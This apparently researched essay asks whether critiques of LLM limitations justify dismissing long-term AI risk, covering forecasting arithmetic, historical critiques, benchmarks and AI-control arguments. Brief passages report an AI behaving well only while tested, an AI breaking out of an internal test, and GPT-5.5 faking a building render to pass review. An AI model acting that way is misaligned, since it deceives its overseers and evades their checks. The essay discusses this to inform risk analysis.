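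He also quotes only the short end of the range. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 for one like deep learning. Alexander calls the rule "a useful upper bound" because he expects growing numbers of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to speed up progress. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt this. AI researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. If that holds for AI, the field's growth could slow the search for a replacement for the transformer.

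Even if the next big advance comes on schedule, it may not supply X. For example, it could make AI much better at controlling robots without improving continual learning.

These weaknesses count against Alexander's forecast, but they give little support to premise (c), which requires confidence that superintelligence won't come soon. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that progress in AI comes "in irregular, and often unanticipated spurts". They were replying to people who expect smooth exponential growth, but anyone who accepts their point should hesitate to rule out a spurt in the next ten years. Newport says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Even if he is right, premise (c) also covers every other laboratory and methods that nobody has tried yet. Confident forecasts of slow progress have also been badly wrong before. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International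 Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that forecasters with excellent records in a 2022 tournament gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025.

### How far should one critique move the estimate?

A worked example shows how the premises combine. All of its inputs are invented, and nobody should read the results as a forecast.

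Suppose the odds are even that present methods suffice to build dangerous AI. If they do, let there be an 80% chance that someone builds it within ten years. If they don't, it needs a new advance. Alexander's rule with T = 9 gives 10/19, a little over half, for an advance as big as the transformer within ten years. Halving that, because the advance may not suffice, leaves 26%. The overall chance of dangerous AI within ten years is then:

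0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 26% = 53%

Suppose a careful critique now appears. Critics can find failures in any AI system, so it might have appeared even if present methods suffice. But suppose it was three times as likely to appear if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the even odds become three to one against, and the chance that present methods suffice drops from 50% to 25%.

| | Chance that present methods suffice | Chance of dangerous AI within ten years |
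|---|---|---|
| Before the critique | 50% | 53% |
| After the critique | 25% | 40% |
| If it were certain that they do not suffice | 0% | 26% |

So the critique should lower the reader's estimate noticeably. But even proof that present methods could never produce dangerous AI would only halve the estimate, because the rest of the risk comes from methods the critic did not examine. The effect also shrinks over longer periods. Over thirty years, the rule gives a 30/39 chance of a new advance, and halving that leaves 38% even if present methods are certain to fail.

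Suppose, again as an invented figure, that someone is willing to ignore a chance below 1%. To justify dismissing the long-term risk, they would have to rule out both routes almost completely. On the first route, the chance that present methods suffice would have to fall to about 1.25%, even if no other method could ever work. Four independent critiques, each three times likelier if present methods fall short, would be enough, because together they multiply the odds that present methods fall short by 81. But published critiques of LLMs tend to describe the same few weaknesses, so counting each one as independent evidence would overstate the case against present methods.

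The second route is harder to rule out. To get below 1% when present methods are certain to fail, a reader would have to put the chance that the next advance suffices below 2%, instead of the 50% in the example. Assuming that the advance is rarer is not enough. Even if AGI needs something as new as neural networks were in the 1950s, about seventy years ago, the rule gives 10/80, and half of that is still about 6%. The reader therefore needs a reason to think that no machine could do what X requires, or that finding one that could will take centuries. Lists of things LLMs get wrong don't provide such a reason. Russell asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

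The risk could also be small if people were likely to contain an AI that could escape control. If they would fail only 2% of the time, even the original 53% chance of building such an AI gives about a 1% risk of losing control. Some people dismiss the long-term risk for this reason, which doesn't depend on LLMs having any limits.

### Premise (d): is a distant risk worth working on now?

Even if the first three premises are true and dangerous AI is at least several decades away, the right time to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. In response to such premises, Russell imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid that will hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. An emergency project would start at once, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

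Russell thought Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars left out that companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggested comparing AI instead to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

The asteroid analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks a threat can wait just because it is distant, but it assumes that astronomers know the asteroid is coming, when it will hit and what could deflect it. People who worry about superintelligence know none of this. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that a sensible response to a threat needs a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the science behind it, and they thought climate change and gene editing met this standard but AI did not. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. When it began, people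 could usefully have asked what an industrial world would be like, but they could not have prepared for computers.

Money and attention spent on superintelligence can't go to other problems. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a Physics Today review of Russell's book, praises the writing but complains that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice. Dubhashi and Lappin cited reports that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in some Western countries within a few decades, and saw no plausible government plans for dealing with it. Unlike an asteroid that was certain to hit, a risk of unknown size doesn't justify dropping almost everything else.

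In 2021, Alexander answered the worry about not knowing what to prepare. He accepted that people can't easily fix a problem before they have examples of it, but said that much long-term research consists of producing small, harmless examples early. In one case, an AI learned to recognise when researchers were testing it, behaved well during the test, and went back to its faulty behaviour afterwards. This makes a neat paper when it happens in a laboratory but would be a disaster in a system that ran weapons, so Alexander would rather researchers studied the problem while the stakes are low. For dangers too remote to produce even small examples, he pointed to the Y2K bug. Programmers in 1970 could not have predicted the computers of 2000, but they could have seen that storing years as two digits would eventually cause trouble.

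Dubhashi and Lappin partly agreed. They praised early papers on AI safety that tied the concern to real machine-learning systems and discussed practical engineering. Premise (d) is therefore a weak argument for dismissing the long-term concern, since even its supporters think some work is worth doing now. It does support keeping that work modest while the risk is distant and its form unclear. Criticism of present methods can also affect which safety work is worthwhile. If Byrnes is right that dangerous AI will come from a method other than LLMs, safety techniques that apply only to LLMs may be useless against it.

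### AI as normal technology

Russell complained in 2019 that sceptics had failed to explain why superintelligent AI would remain under human control. *AI as Normal Technology* is the most developed attempt at an explanation, and the best argument that the limits of AI and its slow adoption should change policy. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with people in charge throughout.

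They begin by distinguishing between inventing a method, building products from it, and getting people and organisations to use them, each of which can only happen so fast. They collected about fifty applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors already knew about. A study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines.

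The second part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but their concern is power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment, and they don't think capability automatically leads to it. People who fear superintelligence mostly try to ensure that a very powerful AI would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent AI from getting that much power, using audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security principle of giving each system only the access it needs. They think organisations would do much of this anyway. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone put it in charge of anything important.

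They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. YR4 is a useful contrast with Russell's asteroid. When a risk may be zero, research is a better first step than an emergency project.

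Governments might try to contain a superintelligence by restricting powerful AI to a few companies, through licences, export controls and bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, such restrictions would make things worse by concentrating power and leaving society dependent on a few models with the same flaws. Computer worms in the 2000s similarly spread through the many machines running Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society more resilient, with early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. These measures would help whichever view is right. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour releasing models openly, and admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

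None of this requires LLMs to stop improving. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that disappointment with GPT-5 should not make people more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less sympathetic. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. But they conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to build better AI systems without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement.

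By July 2026 this exception had become more prominent. In the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still doubted that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. The hard part of curing a disease, for example, is running clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients however clever the researchers are. He also reported his team's tests of AI agents from three leading companies. Over about two years the agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to recognise their own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is very useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, but much less useful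 if it can fail at random on any of them.

Limits of present methods do matter here. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay with early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. If that limit lasts, the exception Narayanan allows for won't arise soon. But Williams cites METR's assessment that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and reports that a mathematician there, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Four months earlier, Narayanan had said that LLMs seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He could reply that computers can easily check proofs but not most research, but the gap he described looks smaller than it did in July.

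The argument from slow adoption is much more convincing about jobs than about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to admitting this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not of risk. They agreed that the two need separate arguments, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same is true of an AI that breaks out of a test, since breaking into a computer doesn't require anything like the clinical trials that can delay a cure.

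The Hugging Face attack counts both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor. They had written that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it, and that companies would shut down and redesign systems that misbehaved in low-stakes settings. But the attack came from an internal test that OpenAI had kept running despite earlier misbehaviour. Ordinary care would probably have prevented it, though. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such care, and they predict that controlling far more advanced AI won't need a scientific breakthrough either. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens insists that technical progress on alignment is urgent and suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

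Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument does not justify dismissing the long-term risk. They want more research on AI risks, including work with people who disagree with them, and want governments to be ready to change course. They oppose expensive and restrictive action based on a danger that may not exist. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to such scepticism, thinks its best arguments show at most that people who expect superintelligence soon are wrong about speed and scale, and that they may still be right about where AI is heading.

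### When a critique should lower concern

How much a reader should change their mind depends on what they believed before. Byrnes already expects dangerous AI to come from something other than LLMs, so another account of their limits gives him no reason to worry less. Someone who was sure bigger LLMs would become superintelligent has much more to reconsider, particularly if the critic explains why the limit comes from the design and why an AI would need the missing ability to escape control.

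It also depends on what the reader was planning to do. One of Alexander's commenters complained about people who defend their concern by saying that even a 10% risk is too high, then give up artistic projects or redirect money from starving children as if the danger were certain. Another replied that if a 10% risk justifies a precaution, a clever argument that the risk is 82% rather than 90% is no reason to drop it. Both are right. In the invented example, a precaution worth taking at 10% is still worth taking after the best possible critique, which leaves the risk at 26%. But a decision that made sense only if dangerous AI was more likely than not should change once the first critique lowers the estimate from 53% to 40%.

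Critiques matter most to people whose concern rests on a short timeline. Suppose the same example covers three years instead of ten, with a 60% chance of dangerous AI in that time if present methods suffice. If they don't, someone has to discover a new method and then develop it. Allowing two years for development leaves one year for discovery, for which the rule gives a chance of 1/10, or 5% after halving. The overall chance starts at just under a third, and proof that present methods don't suffice would cut it to 5%. (The same two-year allowance hardly affects the ten-year figures.) A new method has very little time to arrive and mature within three years, so nearly all of the short-term risk depends on the methods that critics can test. Someone who supports an emergency halt to AI development, or has stopped saving for retirement, because they expect LLMs to become uncontrollable by 2029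 should therefore take a good critique of LLMs very seriously. If it holds up, they have good reason to start saving again, but they still have reason to worry about the 2030s, because a new method might arrive within a decade.

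## How have published lists of AI's weaknesses held up?

Most critiques combine a finding, that a certain system fails at a certain task, with a forecast, that systems of the same kind will keep failing at it. Later progress doesn't make a sound finding about a 2018 system false, but it can prove the forecast wrong at any time. Someone who fears that LLMs will become uncontrollable by 2029 can therefore take comfort from a critique only if its forecast turns out to be right.

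### Perceptrons (1969)

The oldest famous example is *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. A perceptron is a very simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold.

No choice of weights lets the unit compute "exclusive or", which means switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights a and b and threshold t, the unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on when only the first input is on, so a > t, and when only the second is on, so b > t. Adding these gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so a + b > t and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

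Minsky and Papert proved more general results of this kind, which still hold because they are theorems. For example, perceptrons whose detectors each cover only a small part of a picture cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece.

Minsky and Papert's forecast was much weaker. They suspected that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", but they had no proof. A second layer is enough to compute exclusive or. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third switches on only when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers lacked a good way to train such networks. In the 1980s they popularised back-propagation, which adjusts the weights in every layer, and companies still train LLMs with it.

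Many people nevertheless applied a result about single-layer networks to all neural networks. Triple Ampersand (2020) recounts the popular story that the book brought on an "AI winter" lasting a decade and a half. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) disputes this. In Olazaran's account, researchers at the time disagreed about what the proofs implied, and the view that neural networks had to be abandoned became official because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was gaining institutions, money and authority. Minsky and Papert were among the leaders of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules.

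Funding also mattered, independently of the book. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes a US Navy research official on how much more the Pentagon's research agency spent on symbolic AI than the Navy spent on the perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt. Papert (1988) described the standard history as a "romantic story" with a fairytale quality, though he admitted he was not a neutral observer. The episode is therefore good evidence that people overextend correct critiques, but not that a critique alone can stop a field.

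### Lake and Baroni's commands

Two of the critiques that Ngo summarised in 2018 are now old enough to check. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether neural networks could combine familiar words in new ways. Its test, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands, such as "jump around left twice", built from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of the recurrent network, then the standard design for translation.

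When they trained the networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best one got 99.8% right. When they trained the networks only on commands that took up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that took 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. These scores come from two different networks, but the variant that did best across all the experiments fell even further, from 99.7% to 13.8%. Its few successes were nearly all on the shortest of the new sequences. Telling the networks how long each answer should be raised the best score only to 60.2%.

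In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues soon found that SCAN, which Baroni had helped create, did not always test the kind of generalisation it was meant to. Networks that did well on it could also do badly at turning actions back into commands. But *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) changed the test to use new combinations of familiar words and confirmed the original conclusion. By 2019 networks with a different design were doing better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests they had not fully learned any of the rules.

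LLMs did much better. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed a model 14 worked examples of how to split a command into shorter ones and translate those in turn. The model then got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer sequences. With ordinary step-by-step prompting it got only 16%, so much of the improvement came from the researchers showing it how to split the problem. A year later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard neural network could learn to combine words about as systematically as people do, if its training gave it practice in doing this.

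In 2017, Lake and Baroni were careful to write only about standard recurrent networks. Their results seemed to support a broader, older claim in philosophy and cognitive science that neural networks can't learn systematic rules. That claim now looks wrong, though their results were sound.

### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus's *Deep learning*, from January 2018, is harder to score because most of its ten limits came without a test that a later system could pass, although the evidence behind them was concrete. In one experiment, researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages given to question-answering systems, and average accuracy across sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. In another, a system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.

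| Limit in 2018 | What later systems did | What persists |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | LLMs can use a new word after reading one definition | Training takes far more text than anyone could read |
| Learns shallowly and transfers poorly | One model can translate, write code and do mathematics | Success at one puzzle doesn't guarantee success at a similar one |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | LLMs read and write deeply nested sentences and code | Image models in 2025 still mixed up the parts of crowded scenes |
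| Struggles with open-ended inference | LLMs draw everyday conclusions that no text spells out | Long projects with unclear goals remain difficult |
| Is not transparent | Reasoning models write out their steps | The steps don't always match how the model reached its answer |
| Makes poor use of prior knowledge | LLMs apply physics and history learned from text | Developers still struggle to correct a single fact inside a model |
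| Can't inherently tell causes from correlations | LLMs can explain the difference and propose experiments | Researchers dispute how general this ability is |
| Assumes a stable world | LLMs can look up recent events | Companies normally freeze a model's weights before release |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Error rates have fallen on many tasks | LLMs still invent facts |
| Is hard to engineer with | Companies build many products on LLMs | Nobody can guarantee how a model will behave in a new situation |

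The listed limits on everyday reasoning have held up worst. Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. He knew of nobody who had tried to answer such questions with deep learning, and took them as a sign that AI also needed "entirely different sorts of tools". Any current chatbot can answer them. The complaints about transparency, trust and guarantees have held up much better.

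Marcus worded nine of the ten limits with the phrase "thus far", so later developments can't disprove them as findings. But he also forecast that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and that it would need other techniques to reach AGI. The first forecast was wrong, at least for the eight years since. The second is still open, partly because people disagree about what counts as another technique. LLMs now run programs and search the web, and Marcus could fairly say that these are other techniques supplementing deep learning.

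Marcus thought it was useful for systems to learn without labelled examples, for instance by predicting the next frame of a video, but he didn't expect this to solve the problems on his list. LLMs learn mainly in this way, from text, and they have made several of those problems much smaller.

Optimistic predictions from the time held up no better. Marcus was replying to people such as Ng, who had written in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Marcus was right that machines couldn't yet do many such tasks. He also remarked in passing that apocalyptic fears about AI still seemed like science fiction "for now". None of the ten limits supports that remark without further argument, though a reader could easily have assumed that they did.

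### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a critique of much stronger systems, LLMs that reason at length before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

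On the easiest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although their length limits allowed much more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, hardly helped. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that needs only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

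*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied to *The Illusion of Thinking* within days. Lawsen credited the LLM Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most embarrassing objection was that the models got zero for failing to solve some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Lawsen also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles tested how much a model could write. At about ten tokens (chunks of text) per move, a 15-disk solution takes roughly 330,000 tokens, far above the output limits of 64,000 and 100,000 that Lawsen considered. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models almost always got it right, though Lawsen couldn't afford enough trials for firm statistics.

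Apple's researchers then revised the paper, dropping the impossible crossings and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result held. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within their limits. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. This could explain why a list of moves breaks off, but not why it contains a wrong move near the beginning.

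Small slips are a better explanation for some of the failures. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting 10,000 in a row right is less than 0.005% (0.999^10,000). A model could understand the method and still almost never finish a long puzzle. But slips of this size can't explain why models failed at eleven-move crossings. Shojaee and colleagues also found that one model's performance still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words.

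Later work supports part of each side's case. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models still stumbled on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, but easily solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the tests used only solvable puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave the strategy to many copies of an LLM, asked each for one move at a time, and had the copies vote.

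A limit that looked fundamental in June could be avoided by November by organising existing LLMs better. Shojaee and colleagues could object that this no longer tested the model's own reasoning. They had barred models from writing programs, just as a teacher may ask students to do integration by hand. That restriction is reasonable for studying how a model reasons, but less reasonable for predicting what AI will be able to do, because we can't assume that an AI that escaped human control would work without such tools.

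### Alexander's bet on images

Forecasts are easiest to score when someone writes down in advance what would prove them wrong. In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors, and he expected them to disappear within months. A reader named Vitor thought the problem was as hard as building human-level AI.

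In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander describes a $100 bet on the progress of AI image models. He would win if, by June 2025, the best model could produce an image correct in every detail for three of five prompts, with ten attempts at each. One prompt asked for a stained-glass image of a raven holding a key while perched on a woman's shoulder in a library.

Scott Alexander announced after three months that he had won his bet on image models, but independent evaluators gave the images only one out of five. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus then put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%, according to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022). By January 2024 the score was two. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won.

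Alexander was right that the errors would go away, but it took nearly three years. His win doesn't show that making models larger was enough, because OpenAI had changed the design so that the language model produced the picture itself instead of sending a description to a separate image generator.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that AI had mastered the skill of combining parts correctly. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. Alexander had also found a harder prompt that the model failed. He attributed this to the model losing track of a long list of details, as a person might after hearing it once.

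Marcus's objection is good and applies to any test that has been public for a long time. But his own examples become outdated quickly too. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed all four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut, an example he had used since 2022. By April 2026, Willison (2026) had discussed a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican. One good picture doesn't show that a model gets such requests right every time. Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 will be a fairer test. He expects that failures of this kind will still be easy to find then, because of limits inherent in LLMs.

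### How fast the scores have risen

Two measures give a broader view of the recent pace of progress than any single puzzle or picture. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

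When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later the best score was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Not all of this progress came from better models. For the 16.1% result, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction. The testers also allowed that model up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. A critic can fairly say that the underlying LLMs improved less than the scores suggest, but to a client who receives an acceptable floor plan, it doesn't matter which part of the system improved.

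The other measure is METR's time horizon, the human working time required for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the best public model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours. That would be about five doublings in twenty months, but METR used different tasks at the two dates.

METR's tasks were becoming too easy for models, so in January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Even the larger set soon proved too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. The figure of 27 hours comes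 from newer, harder tasks with answers that METR can check.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks METR's time-horizon measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work. A computer can score all of the tasks, none requires working with anyone else, and mistakes have consequences in only a few. METR admits much of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee who doesn't know the project, since someone familiar with it might need much less time.

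These flaws affect every model METR tests, so they can't easily explain why newer models do so much better than older ones. They could still make progress look more general than it is if models are improving faster at self-contained tasks than at messy ones. Naam has some evidence for this. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Extrapolation can therefore lead forecasters to overestimate AI from a benchmark or critics to underestimate it from a failure, and in neither case does it settle how likely superintelligence is.

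### What AI still does badly in late 2026

Real jobs remain difficult even for the best models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested six models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, not even the two that lead the institute's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 still fails on almost three projects in five.

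Yet Anthropic reports that the same model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. A person who could do that could almost certainly handle ordinary office work, but we can't assume the same of an AI. Researchers often call this uneven ability "jagged". Ability can also be uneven within a single field, as in OpenAI's widely varying success rates on different research tasks.

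Part of the explanation may be that models do best where a computer can check the answer, since developers can then train them on enormous numbers of problems. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but judging a building design takes more than such a check. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model was still flawed. A reviewer had to open the model in the right software and inspect it to notice the problem. AI models are also bad at this kind of review. The Decoder reports that AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

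Task length is a poor guide to these weaknesses. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern doesn't hold across the wider range of work in the Remote Labor Index. A report that AI can do 27-hour tasks therefore doesn't imply that it can do most one-hour tasks.

Other documented weaknesses include invented facts, unreliable performance on repeated attempts, and the inability of released models to keep learning on the job. Critics have made versions of these complaints since at least 2018, so they have outlasted many specific test failures. One reason is that a published test gives companies something definite to fix, whereas a broad complaint can stay true for years while the problem shrinks. "Unreliable", for example, can describe both a system that fails half the time and one that fails once in a thousand attempts.

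The current list may also become outdated faster than Marcus's did. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi notes. Across that range, a weakness that would once have lasted three years would last between one year and a little over two. This assumes that more of the same progress would remove the weakness, which is a reasonable guess for using fiddly design software but much less certain for learning on the job.

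## Have such criticisms been used to dismiss the long-term risk?

In August 2025, two White House officials announced that people who expected dangerous AI soon had been wrong. OpenAI had just released a disappointing model, and journalists and academics were asking whether progress had stalled. This is the clearest case of people using a weakness in present AI to argue against long-term concern, although careful critics of AI seem to have had only a small part in it.

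### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "a significant step along the path to AGI", and many users hoped for a leap as large as the one to GPT-4 in 2023. At launch, OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and the software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question didn't work properly. Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, according to Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*.

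Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Sacks said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, because several companies had models of about the same ability and kept overtaking one another.

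Most of the articles about a stall came after this post. On August 11, the University of Edinburgh published *GPT-5*, an article asking whether AI had just plateaued. The next day The New Yorker (2025) published the article by Newport that the blog post summarises. New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested progress was slowing. Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) drew a similar conclusion in the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, then wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

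Krishnan rejected a predicted date for AGI. Someone could agree with him and still think that AGI in fifteen years deserves a great deal of preparation. Sacks went further and rejected the whole account of how AI might become dangerous.

### Was progress slowing?

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that people were unfairly comparing GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas in 2023 they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. AI companies had released many smaller improvements between the two models, so no single release looked dramatic.

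Lovely's best evidence was METR's time horizon. It was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon therefore grew about 33-fold between the first two models and about 27-fold between the last two. Lovely accepted that this suggested a relative slowdown, but noted that the second jump took 29 months and the first took 34. Allowing for this removes the slowdown. A 33-fold increase is about 5.1 doublings and a 27-fold increase is about 4.8, so the doubling time was:

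34 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 6.7 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4

29 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 6.0 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5

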